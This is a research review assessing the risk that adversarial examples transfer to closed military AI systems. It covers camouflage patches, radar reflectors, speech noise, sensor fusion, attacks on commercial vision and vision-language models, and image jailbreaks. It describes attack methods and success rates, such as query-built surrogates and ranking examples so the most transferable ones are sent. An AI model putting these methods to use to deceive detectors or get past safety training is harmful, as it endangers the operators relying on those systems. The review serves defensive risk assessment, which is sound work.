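Woo and Lee describe the effectiveness and transferability of physical attacks in aerial imagery as "relatively underexplored". Some evidence comes from detectors of ordinary objects seen from the ground. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tests patches made for one detector on several others. Patches made for Faster R-CNN, the architecture in RAND's trial, changed the tested detectors' confidence by 39.1% on average when optimised and tested digitally, and by 52.4% when optimised and tested in the physical world.

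Carrying out an attack physically therefore need not reduce its success beyond the loss from changing models, at least if the attacker can rehearse in front of a real camera. But the objects in these tests included a stop sign, which can fill much of a picture taken at close range. A vehicle seen from the air may cover only a few dozen pixels, so the result is weak evidence about overhead detectors.

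An outsider's chances may be higher than the digital transfer rate multiplied by the rate at which patches survive the camera, because the two rates are probably related. If a third of patches transferred digitally, half of all patches survived the camera, and the two were unrelated, about 17% would do both. Among the 60 deepfake detectors, the attack that looked for changes able to survive slight rotation and noise also transferred much better. A pattern that still works after printing may depend less on the quirks of a single model.

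### A detection every 3.3 seconds

Video gives the defender many chances to see a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues suppose that an attack succeeds on 99 of every 100 frames. They conclude that at 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to follow it.

This assumes that errors are uncorrelated, as a note in their report states, so the attack failing on one frame doesn't change the chance that it fails on the next. The average of 0.3 detections a second doesn't depend on that assumption, but the spacing of the detections does. If the frames are independent, the chance that a vehicle goes undetected for ten seconds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If they are not, the failures can cluster. In five minutes of video, the attack would fail on 90 of 9,000 frames, and all 90 could fall in a single three-second stretch, perhaps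 while the vehicle turns and the patch catches the light differently. The detector would then find nothing for the other 297 seconds.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so some bunching of detections is likely. This partly helps the defender. Detectors raise many false alarms, so tracking software often ignores an object that appears in only one frame. If the software requires two detections in a row, independent detections would meet that requirement only about once in 10,000 frames, or every five and a half minutes. A three-second run of detections would meet it immediately.

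Whether a patch transfers depends largely on the model it was designed against and the model it targets, which don't change from frame to frame. If tests on public models suggest that an outsider's patches succeed 50% of the time, for example, half of the patches might work on nearly every frame and the other half on almost none. If each patch instead worked on a random half of the frames, any video detector would find the vehicle within a fraction of a second. Testers should therefore report how success varies between patches as well as the average over all frames.

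None of this helps an agency that relies on single satellite photographs, since the detector then gets one look at the vehicle.

### Radar

Zhang and colleagues also simulated an attack on radar. They trained a detector on MSTAR vehicles inserted into larger radar scenes, and it reached a mean average precision of 57%. They then added the simulated echo of a reflector, an object that strongly returns radar signals and appears as a bright spot, to the centre of each vehicle. The score fell to 32%. Reflectors placed at random in the scene left the score at 57%. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors on the vehicles, its score recovered to 56%.

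Reflectors placed like this don't exploit a particular model, so the attacker needs no surrogate and the agency gains nothing by keeping its detector secret. Retraining worked much better. But an agency has to notice an attack before it can retrain, and Zhang and colleagues concede that attacks meant to hide things are hard to notice. The retrained detector was also tested on the same kind of reflector in the same position, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against a different arrangement. Zhang and colleagues consider the tactic a poor one anyway, because a bright spot attracts attention and the defender can send a camera to look.

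Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, measured transfer between radar classifiers in simulation. They trained several networks on MSTAR and used an optimiser to place simulated reflectors so that the attack would work from many viewing angles. Against AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, the attack had an average fooling rate of 69.1%, compared with 7.4% for random arrangements visible from the same angles. The model's own weaknesses therefore account for most of the effect.

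Arrangements computed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet, an older network designed for photographs, 76.9% of the time, higher than the white-box rate. Arrangements computed on the other surrogates succeeded less often when moved to a different network. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, was the hardest target with every surrogate. An outsider's success thus depended on both networks, and it dropped least with a surrogate built for the task.

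These rates probably overstate how well an attack would work on a closed operational classifier, because every network was trained on MSTAR. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *SRAW-Attack* that radar classifiers rely too much on the image background. If networks trained on MSTAR rely on the ground at its test sites, they share a weakness that a classifier trained on other terrain might not have. Lemeire and colleagues note that radar images are expensive to collect and label, and the scarcity of data could hurt an agency more than secrecy helps it.

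Nobody had physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a radar system when Lemeire and colleagues reviewed the field. Their simulation leaves out radar shadows and signals that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. It also assumes that the attacker knows the radar's specifications well and can position everything precisely, and the reflectors lose their effect if the vehicle moves relative to them. However, people find radar images hard to read and may not recognise a suspicious one, so the attacker has less need to make the change look natural than with a visible pattern on a car roof.

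### Intercepted speech

Among RAND's sensor tests, the speech test comes closest to measuring transfer. Zhang and colleagues used a well-known attack that adds faint noise to a recording so that a speech-to-text program transcribes it incorrectly. They computed the noise using one such program, then tested the altered recordings on a different model that identifies speakers. That model's average accuracy on Mandarin recordings fell from 82% to 70%.

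Crude distortions of the recording, which need no model, cut accuracy to 56% and 32%. The comparison supports the team's view that simpler methods are often better, but it is a severe test of transfer because the surrogate and the target performed different tasks. The team also found that statistical analysis could easily separate the crude distortions from ordinary recordings, while the computed attack was much harder to detect.

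Zhang and colleagues cite a later attack on speaker recognition that succeeded 34% to 68% of the time when transferred between models and datasets. Its designers developed it by querying a model. Zhang and colleagues caution that such experiments usually take place in quiet rooms. When Zhang's team sent its own recordings by radio, static ruined the transcription of both altered and unaltered clips.

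### Combining sensors

A printed pattern that fools a camera does not affect a radar, so Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion, which combines the results of several sensors. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each miss 20% of vehicles and each report a vehicle in 5% of empty places, independently of one another. Suppose also that an attacker then blinds the camera completely.

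| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Vehicles missed, no attack | Vehicles missed, camera blinded | False alarms, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports it | 0.8% | 4.0% | 14.3% |
| At least two sensors report it | 10.4% | 36.0% | 0.7% |

With a majority vote, an attack on one sensor more than triples the share of vehicles missed, because both of the other sensors must then detect the vehicle. The more sensitive rule performs far better under attack but produces about 20 times as many false alarms, which people have to check.

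Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and by their account two of the three failed to identify her correctly. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its label for her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

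They advise against simple voting for this reason. The software should instead keep a record of every object and match new detections to it, whatever their current label. This would also weaken many untargeted attacks, since the software would keep tracking an altered lorry even if the camera labelled it a building. If a patch stopped the camera from detecting anything, the other sensors would still have to fill the gap.

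For camera-only sensing, Zhang and colleagues recommend running detectors on the same image at several magnifications, because a patch that works at one scale may fail at another. They don't report testing this. Attackers can also design patches to work at several scales, and the team designed one of its own to withstand changes of scale, so an agency should measure the benefit on its own system.

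In a later study, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, RAND researchers argue that better fusion will not end the contest between hiding and finding. They expect AI to improve finding by quickly combining data from many sensors, and armies to respond with more elaborate deception, some of it planned by AI.

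### Two verdicts from RAND

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies. They argue that the attacks require too much knowledge and are hard to deliver, and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. They also failed to reproduce a few published attacks, which led them to suspect that some papers report only their best examples.

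The 2022 report's conclusion is narrower than it may seem. Because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference, the team did not study decoys, which make a detector see things that aren't there. They also left out attacks delivered through a hacked network. Their optical trial tested one method of making patches, and later work found effects at greater heights. The report also predates the chatbots now on military networks. Staff can upload an outsider's picture to these chatbots unchanged, which lets the outsider skip the physical steps of an attack.

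In September 2026 the European arm of the same organisation, RAND, published a more worried assessment, *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. It argues that governments should treat attacks on military AI as a risk to strategic stability, the condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first or escalate a crisis. The two assessments have different aims.

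| | RAND, 2022 | RAND Europe, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an enemy hide an object from a detector, and at what cost? | What could attacks on AI do to relations between states? |
| Systems | Software that reads camera images, radar images and intercepted speech | AI in military decision-making, critical infrastructure, and command and control, including nuclear |
| Method | Field trial, simulations and laboratory tests | Analysis of five scenarios |

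Much of RAND Europe's 2026 argument would hold even if most attacks failed. RAND Europe warns that the belief that British systems are vulnerable could by itself weaken the country's credibility with allies and enemies. It also warns that commanders may be unable to tell an ordinary malfunction from a deliberate attack, or to work out who was responsible. For example, if fog caused a detector to miss a missile launcher during a crisis and the commander suspected sabotage, the situation could escalate even though nobody had attacked the detector. A low transfer rate doesn't remove that danger, but good records of how often the detector fails without an attack would reduce it.

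RAND Europe used the scenarios to illustrate the range of possible consequences, so they can't show how likely a transfer attack is to succeed. An agency that wants to estimate that likelihood will learn more from the 2022 experiments, despite their limits. The 2026 study is more useful for judging how much harm a successful attack could do. Its recommendations include fallback options for when a system fails, reviews after serious incidents, and ways for rival governments to communicate.

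The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* takes a position between the two. Drawing on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, it argues that military AI's vulnerabilities are not fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, but that their consequences grow once commanders depend on it. Like the RAND Europe study, it relies on expert judgement and reports no measured success rates.

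### Government research programmes

Shipp, Clouse and colleagues wrote *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) on behalf of a working group from the US Army, the NSA and other defence bodies. They describe transferability as "especially of interest for the government sector", where models may not be openly available. They make this remark in a passage about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. They add that simple changes to the training procedure can make poisoned examples useless, and they ask for statistical tests in place of single striking examples. Such tests would also improve the evidence on adversarial patches.

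Shipp and colleagues count DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme among the successes in this research, but they report no transfer measurements from it. DARPA later started SABER, a programme to build a team that assesses battlefield AI systems by attacking them. Such a team could run a test missing from both RAND's trial and Woo and Lee's. It would make patches on a surrogate trained on different pictures, film them from the same heights as white-box patches and random ones, and run all the footage through a detector that the patch makers could not inspect.

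## Tests and recorded incidents on deployed closed systems

Among the systems outsiders can test, commercial AI services are the most similar to closed government models, because their owners also keep the parameters, the architecture and most details of the training data secret.

Attack results on public commercial models apply best to the commercial models on GenAI.mil, which belong to the same families, and much less to a detector that an agency trained on its own radar images. Commercial models and the open models that researchers use as surrogates were both trained largely on pictures and text from the internet, so they probably share many fragile features that a privately trained model would lack. Researchers can also query a commercial service. Even those who make their adversarial examples without queries must submit them to count how many worked, and can then publish the most successful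 method. An outsider attacking an agency's model gets no such count. Published success rates on commercial systems therefore probably overstate the risk to a private government model.

### A surrogate built from the target's answers

The best-known early attack on hosted models, described in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), relied on queries. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST digits to services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Each service automatically trained a classifier and returned a label for any image they submitted, without revealing the classifier's parameters.

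The team began with 100 to 150 digits, had the service label them, and trained a small surrogate on the answers. They then made a new picture from each old one:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_k(x))

Here k is the label the service gave x, F_k is the surrogate's score for that label, and λ is a step size. The new picture lies in the direction where the surrogate's score changes fastest, so the service's answer to it helps locate the service's decision boundary. Each round doubled the collection, so starting from 100 digits, the team had used 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. They then made adversarial examples on the surrogate with the fast gradient sign method.

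MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits when the surrogate started from digits in the MNIST test set, and 78.72% when it started from digits the team drew on a laptop trackpad. With surrogates trained on 800 queries, Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The three classifiers mislabelled only 5 to 8% of clean digits. The perturbation budget was 0.3 of the full pixel range. The team had commissioned the classifiers itself and chosen the dataset, so it knew all ten labels in advance.

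This attack cannot begin against a target that accepts no queries, because it needs the target's labels. The surrogate's accuracy gives an idea of how much those labels helped. With only the hand-drawn digits, it classified 18.70% of test digits correctly, not much better than guessing, and after six rounds of queries it reached 67.00%. An outsider who cannot query an agency's model needs a large labelled dataset of their own or a suitable public model.

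One of the paper's results on defences applies even without queries. The team adversarially trained its own model with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. One-step attacks using the model's own gradient succeeded 10.12% of the time, whereas examples made on the surrogate succeeded 38.54% of the time. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which training flattens the loss close to each picture but leaves the weakness further out. The surrogate was not trained this way, so its gradient still pointed towards the weakness. An agency that tests a hardened model only with a one-step white-box attack could therefore underestimate what an outsider can do. When the team trained with a budget of 0.3, the surrogate's examples succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

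### Four commercial vision services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured how well attacks transferred to commercial services when the services' answers were not used to make them. They tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, and the services of the Chinese companies Alibaba (Aliyun) and Baidu. They trained surrogates to recognise objects, using about 500 pictures from each of ten ImageNet classes, and to tell men from women, using 10,000 photographs of faces. They varied the surrogate's architecture, depth, pretraining and training data, and used nine attack methods, which gave 180 combinations. Applying each combination to 200 pictures per task produced 36,000 adversarial examples for each task.

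Scoring the answers was difficult because a commercial service may return several labels for the same picture, such as "sports", "sphere" and "baseball", each with a confidence score, rather than choosing one from a short list. Mao and colleagues used each service's answers to the clean pictures to list by hand which labels counted as correct. They also ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon and below 10% for the Chinese services. The table gives average rates over the combinations that used ResNet surrogates.

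| Service | Correct object label missing | Surrogate's wrong label present | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

Mao and colleagues describe these averages as what an inexperienced attacker would get by choosing a combination at random. They warn against ranking the services by these averages, since the thresholds and lists of accepted labels affect the scores. The services had similar accuracy on clean images but differed about fourfold in how often an attack removed the correct label, so an agency cannot infer robustness from accuracy.

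An attacker who knew which surrogate and attack method worked best would cause more errors. Mao and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to attacks from VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers. Adding up its estimates for the best combination, VGG-16 and the fast gradient sign method, gives error rates of about 45% for Google, 42% for Baidu, 30% for Alibaba and 29% for Amazon. But they had to query the services to find this combination.

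Several beliefs from laboratory tests did not hold on these services. One was that simpler surrogates work better. Among the VGG networks, the 16-layer network beat those with 11, 13 and 19 layers by about 8 points, and the depth of a ResNet made no difference to attacks on object recognition. This only partly contradicts Demontis and colleagues, who defined a simple surrogate by the stability of its loss, not its number of layers. No architecture did best across the services, contrary to an earlier finding that VGG surrogates transfer well to models of every family while others transfer only within their own.

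The gap between the surrogate's final probabilities for its two most likely labels predicted an attack's success much better than the gap between its raw scores. Raw scores can grow without increasing the model's confidence in its answer. The results also gave little support to the belief that an attacker should push the raw scores as far apart as possible.

Pretraining the surrogate raised its accuracy by about five points. With pretraining, the service returned the surrogate's wrong label more often, but omitted the correct label slightly less often. Mao and colleagues conclude that similarity between a surrogate and a target is harder to define than researchers had assumed, and that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error. An attacker cannot use trial and error on a closed government model, but can still practise on other models.

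*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* had found that targeted examples rarely transfer, and the tests on commercial services partly supported this. The services' answers included the surrogate's label for an altered picture in 3 to 10% of cases. This is a lenient test of a targeted attack, because most of the methods accepted whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, and a service could return several labels at once.

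One-step attacks transferred better than attacks with many steps, as laboratory tests had suggested. This may be because a one-step attack changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, while a longer attack may change some pixels by less. Mao and colleagues found that the error rate had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the overall length of the change, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any one pixel.

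One experiment added random patterns that moved every value in a picture up or down by 0.1, drawing up to 1,000 patterns for each picture until one fooled the surrogate. These pictures caused errors 39.1% of the time on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon, far above the averages for the gradient methods. Some of the errors may be due to degraded pictures, because the experiment did not test random patterns that had not first fooled a surrogate. Either way, an attacker who can make large changes may not need gradients.

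The choice of service explained about 65% of the variation in error rates on the object task. Adding the surrogate's pretraining and training data raised this to 66%, and adding the attack method raised it to 90%. The surrogate's training thus seems to have made almost no difference. This may not contradict the matching rule that Fenaux and colleagues found, because every surrogate was a ResNet trained on the same ten classes, and none may have been much closer to the services' models than the others.

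### Changing what a vision-language model describes

Most of the newer tests concern vision-language models. An attacker usually alters one picture to try to make the model describe a different one, for instance to describe a duck on a pond as a rusty piece of metal in water. This attack is targeted, meaning it succeeds only if the description resembles the second picture. The attacker computes the alteration using public image encoders.

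These attacks used to fail more often on commercial systems. One attack on Google's Bard in 2023 succeeded 22% of the time. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined failed attempts and found that the changes were spread over the picture like uniform noise. The commercial models ignored these changes or called the picture "blurry" or "abstract". Their attack, M-Attack, concentrates recognisable details of the second picture in the altered one. They report success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

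Two papers from 2026 repeated M-Attack on newer systems and proposed stronger attacks. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested the other three models in the table. Both used a budget of 16/255 and 100 pairs of pictures. None of the attacks in the table queried the target while making the altered picture. The table gives the best of the three versions of the 2023 attack.

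| Target | An attack from 2023 | M-Attack (2025) | The paper's own attack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4% | 96% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 9% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3% | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 85% | 97% |

An agency that tested its model with the 2023 attack would have concluded that the model was nearly immune. Adding two more public models to the surrogates raised the success rate of M-Attack-V2, the newer attack in the lower half of the table, to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. M-Attack-V2 also succeeded at least 90% of the time on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at every step size tested. GenAI.mil offers ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, so each model family on the platform has a public member that these attacks can fool more than half the time, though the government's versions may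 respond differently.

Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. M-Attack succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 but only 40% on the GPT-6 models, while its success rate on Anthropic's models rose from 9% on Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Sonnet 5.5. Some of the difference may come from the tests, which used different surrogates, M-Attack settings and judge models. Even so, an agency that updates its model every month cannot assume that last month's test results still apply.

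Both papers set a low threshold for success. Another AI model compared the target's descriptions of the altered picture and of the picture the attacker wanted it to see, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. Any score of at least 0.3 counted as a success. The scoring seems consistent, since people who checked 300 of the judgements in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* agreed with the AI judge on 93.7% of them.

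The papers also counted how many keywords for the second picture appeared in the model's answer. The results for M-Attack-V2, using the same surrogates as in the table, were as follows.

| Target | Judged similar | At least half the keywords | All the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 88% | 48% |

The attacker thus gets the model to report the general idea she intended much more often than the details. The first column of figures is the better guide to her chances of passing off a missile launcher as any harmless object, while the last column is closer to her chances of making the model report a particular type of vehicle at a particular kind of site.

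With 100 pairs, chance can move a rate of 60% by about ten points in either direction. M-Attack-V2 scored 60% on GPT-6 Astra in the main comparison and 68% in a separate test. A difference of a few points between attacks is therefore little evidence that one is better.

Reasoning may not help a model much against adversarial images. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on OpenAI's o3, which can reason about an image before it answers. In some cases, o3 noticed odd marks in the image but still described what the attacker wanted. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, however, reports weaker attack results on models with enhanced reasoning. Limiting how much the attacker can change the image does help the defender. With a budget of 4/255, every attack tested in the M-Attack-V2 paper remained weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

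### How much the queries add

The attack in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* has two versions. Both look for the parts of a picture that most influence a model's description and concentrate the changes there. One version finds these parts by sending the target 121 queries per picture. The other finds them with a public model, Qwen3-VL, and never contacts the target. Comparing the two can be used to estimate how much less effective the attack is when the attacker cannot query the target.

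| Target | No queries to the target | 121 queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% |

The queries added four to six points, which could be chance with 100 pictures. An agency therefore gains little against this method by refusing queries, as long as its model processes pictures much as public models do. A model trained on radar images might process them differently.

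The results in the "no queries" column still benefited from access to commercial systems, because the designers could see how their attacks performed and adjust the method. M-Attack-V2 reports that its surrogates were chosen by measuring success on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that its step size was the one that worked best on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An outsider whose real target is closed to her could also choose surrogates by testing on older public models, but she could not tune the step size on the target itself, though success varied little with the step size.

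Queries matter more when the attacker can keep adjusting a picture until it works. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) tested such attacks on models that returned the probability of each word in the answer. Starting with a picture transferred from another model, instead of starting from scratch, raised the success rate from 45.6% to 84.2% on the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and from 10.5% to 80.7% on the 90-billion-parameter version. A dishonest employee with an account on a government platform could also start with a picture made on a public model, though the gain would probably be smaller if the platform returned only text.

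### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

The same paper found targeted attacks harder than untargeted ones, as with image classifiers. Its targeted attacks worked on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 even when the attacker could not see the model's word probabilities, but they worked on Alibaba's Qwen models and Llama only when the attacker could. A more capable model may therefore sometimes be easier to steer.

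Few papers directly compare targeted and untargeted attacks on closed systems, because most recent ones report only targeted attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports untargeted attacks. In its test, four small OpenAI models had to judge whether pictures matched their captions after both had been altered. An attack made using one small public model as the surrogate succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 33% on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. These rates are lower than many of the targeted ones above, but that doesn't mean untargeted attacks are harder, because this test used an older attack, only one surrogate, and a question with only two answers.

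*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, and attributed this to a larger gap between surrogate and target. The finding is consistent with the low success rates of older attacks and the high success rates of attacks that use several surrogates.

### Images meant to make a model comply

Attacks that try to make a model obey a harmful request transfer much less well. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 open models, looking for single images that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests and would also work on other models. Transfer partly succeeded when two models had started from identical parameters and one had received more training. Otherwise it rarely worked, and it failed even between models with the same starting point if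 their makers had joined the image encoder to the language model in a different number of training stages.

Results on closed systems are better for the attacker, but success rates are still low. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) made images on a public Qwen model with a budget of 32/255, twice that of the description attacks, and sent them to three older commercial models. The average success rate over four sets of harmful requests was 17.0% for GPT-4o, 29.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rates varied widely between sets, from 11.4% to 58.7% on Gemini.

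Attacks can make a model misdescribe a picture much more readily than they can make it disobey its training. Both kinds of attack are targeted, so the need for a particular answer can't be the whole explanation. A likely reason is that a description attack only has to change what the image encoder passes on, which the language model then describes faithfully. Li and colleagues argue that models trained in different ways still learn to pick out the main objects in a scene, which would give their encoders many features in common. A jailbreak also has to change what the language model does next, which depends on its safety training and on how its makers connected it to the encoder, and both differ between companies.

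If this explanation is right, the low success rates of jailbreak images should give little reassurance to an agency that uses a model to describe photographs, because the attacker only needs the model to mistake what a photograph shows. In the jailbreak research, the exception to these low rates is a private model built on the same public model the attacker used. Wang and colleagues' stronger images usually worked against such models.

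### What attackers do outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the attacks described above. Criminals and hostile governments may prefer other methods, as Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, the US government laboratory that collected the MSTAR images, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They doubt that real attackers rely on computing gradients, as most academic attacks do, and cite Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) on this point. They think ordinary hacking of the software around a model is often more practical.

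In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Developers who installed a test version of PyTorch could get the malicious package, which collected user names, system settings and files from their computers. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. People were still finding such models there a year later.

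An agency that builds on public models should take these cases seriously, whatever it thinks of adversarial examples, because an outsider who cannot get into its network may still reach its developers by publishing a model they download. Smith and Ingram recommend checking digital signatures, scanning downloaded models for malicious code and testing them in isolation before use.

However, they judge hacking more practical "assuming cyber access", and attackers who rely on transfer usually have none, as in RAND's field trial. For such attackers, the realistic alternatives to a transfer attack are camouflage, decoys and crude noise. The success of random patterns against the four vision services suggests that such methods can compete with gradient-based attacks when large changes are allowed.

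Gradient attacks also take less effort than they used to. Li and colleagues published their code and a set of finished adversarial examples, so an attacker can now use the method without working out the mathematics. What attackers did before such tools existed is therefore weak evidence of what they will do next.

### Why the public record cannot settle the question

The cases Smith and Ingram describe came to light because malware leaves a file that somebody can find and analyse. A transfer attack is harder to notice because it leaves an ordinary-looking picture and a wrong label. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, and AI incident databases can list such an attack only after someone has noticed and disclosed it.

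A transfer attack on a government model will be publicly recorded only if the agency meets several conditions. It has to discover that the label was wrong, which may never happen if nobody else looks at the picture. It then has to recognise that someone altered the picture on purpose and work out how. A picture made on a surrogate looks much like one made with stolen parameters or through queries, so the agency can infer transfer only by ruling out the other two methods. Finally, it has to be willing to publish a weakness in a system whose existence may be secret.

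Finding no published cases can be weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency notices one in five wrong labels, recognises one in four of those as deliberate, and publishes one in ten of the cases it recognises. Each successful attack then has a 0.5% chance of entering the public record, so the chance that none of ten successful attacks appears there is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%.

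The same reasoning limits the claim that real attackers seldom compute gradients. Investigators learn about attackers' methods mostly from detected attacks, and crude methods are probably easier to detect than faint noise, so the known cases may not be representative. This is not evidence that hidden attacks exist, and an agency that treated every unexplained error as sabotage would face the problem of false alarms that worries RAND Europe.

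Agencies can learn more from their own records than outsiders can learn from public ones. An agency that keeps the pictures its model mislabelled can run them through the public models an outside attacker would most likely have used as surrogates, since an adversarial example will usually fool the surrogate it was made on. But models also make many of the same mistakes on ordinary pictures, so a shared error is only a reason to examine the picture more closely, ideally against a photograph of the same scene from a different source.

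## Estimating the risk to a model that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders cannot tell from public information how often transfer attacks succeed against closed government models, but an agency can estimate this by building attacks on surrogate models and testing them on its own. An outside attacker has a harder problem because she wants to know whether one particular altered photograph will fool a model she cannot query, while the agency only needs to know how often such photographs fool the model. Her uncertainty lowers the agency's risk only if it stops her from trying.

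### An attacker who cannot afford to fail

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that uncertainty about whether an attack will transfer often deters the attacker. They imagine a traveller who wants to get past an airport's face-recognition system without knowing which system it is. He can change his appearance until it fools a surrogate model. Even if the change has an 80% chance of fooling the airport's system too, he runs a 20% risk of detection, and they think he would not take it. They add that state-sponsored spies are just as cautious, because a failed operation can expose their identity and methods. Such attackers need to be nearly certain that one particular input will work, and an average success rate over thousands of inputs does not give them that certainty.

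Katzir and Elovici tested whether an attacker who knows nearly everything about a target except its parameters can be certain that an adversarial example will fool it. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST as the surrogate, then 100 targets with the same design, data and training method, so that only the random starting parameters differed. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digits. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets, and only 2% of the targets gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. Very few digits had examples that fooled at least 80% of the targets. With a larger network, VGG19, on CIFAR-10, the averages were 36% and 23%.

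They also made matching examples on two VGG19 surrogates that differed only in their random start. The two examples in a pair had the same result on a target in 80% of cases, usually because both failed. When they excluded examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. Finally, they replaced the MNIST targets with 100 random forests. The average success rate rose from 8% to 74%, but an example's success on the networks correlated only weakly with its success on the forests (0.24). They conclude that defenders can probably disregard transfer attacks by anyone who is sensitive to failure.

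The method of attack weakens this conclusion. Katzir and Elovici's attack moves along the surrogate's decision boundary, so their examples barely cross it. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries of two networks are close but not identical, so an example that barely crosses one will often fail to cross the other. An attacker with a larger perturbation budget would push examples further past the surrogate's boundary, and her success rate would be higher and probably easier to predict.

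Their measurements also suggest that an attacker can predict more than they acknowledge. On MNIST, the standard deviation of success rates was 0.02 among examples made from the same digit, compared with 0.18 across all examples, so the choice of digit mattered far more than the choice of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across all examples was 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.48 for an average success rate of 36%. If that figure is right, most examples fooled either nearly all of the 100 copies or nearly none, and an attacker could tell the two groups apart by training a few copies of her own. But the figure is hard to reconcile with their remark that near-perfect transfer was extremely rare.

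### Choosing which picture to send

Elovici later co-wrote a paper that does roughly this. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, make adversarial examples on one surrogate and score them on several others:

S(x′) = (1/m) · Σ (1 − pⱼ(x′))

Here m is the number of extra surrogates and pⱼ is the confidence that surrogate j still has in the correct label. If three extra surrogates have confidences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 that an altered photograph shows a lorry, its score is 0.8. If their confidences for a second altered photograph are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its score is 0.3. The attacker would send the first photograph, and she can make this choice without contacting the target.

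On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 25 pairs of surrogate and target models, ordinary PGD examples fooled the target 20% to 60% of the time. The 5% of examples with the highest scores fooled it 93% to 100% of the time. An attacker who can choose among many images can therefore get close to the certainty that Katzir and Elovici thought out of reach. However, all the models were trained on the same public images, so the result is weak evidence about a target trained on private data. On a small set of road signs, the ranking was less reliable, and the top-ranked examples sometimes failed.

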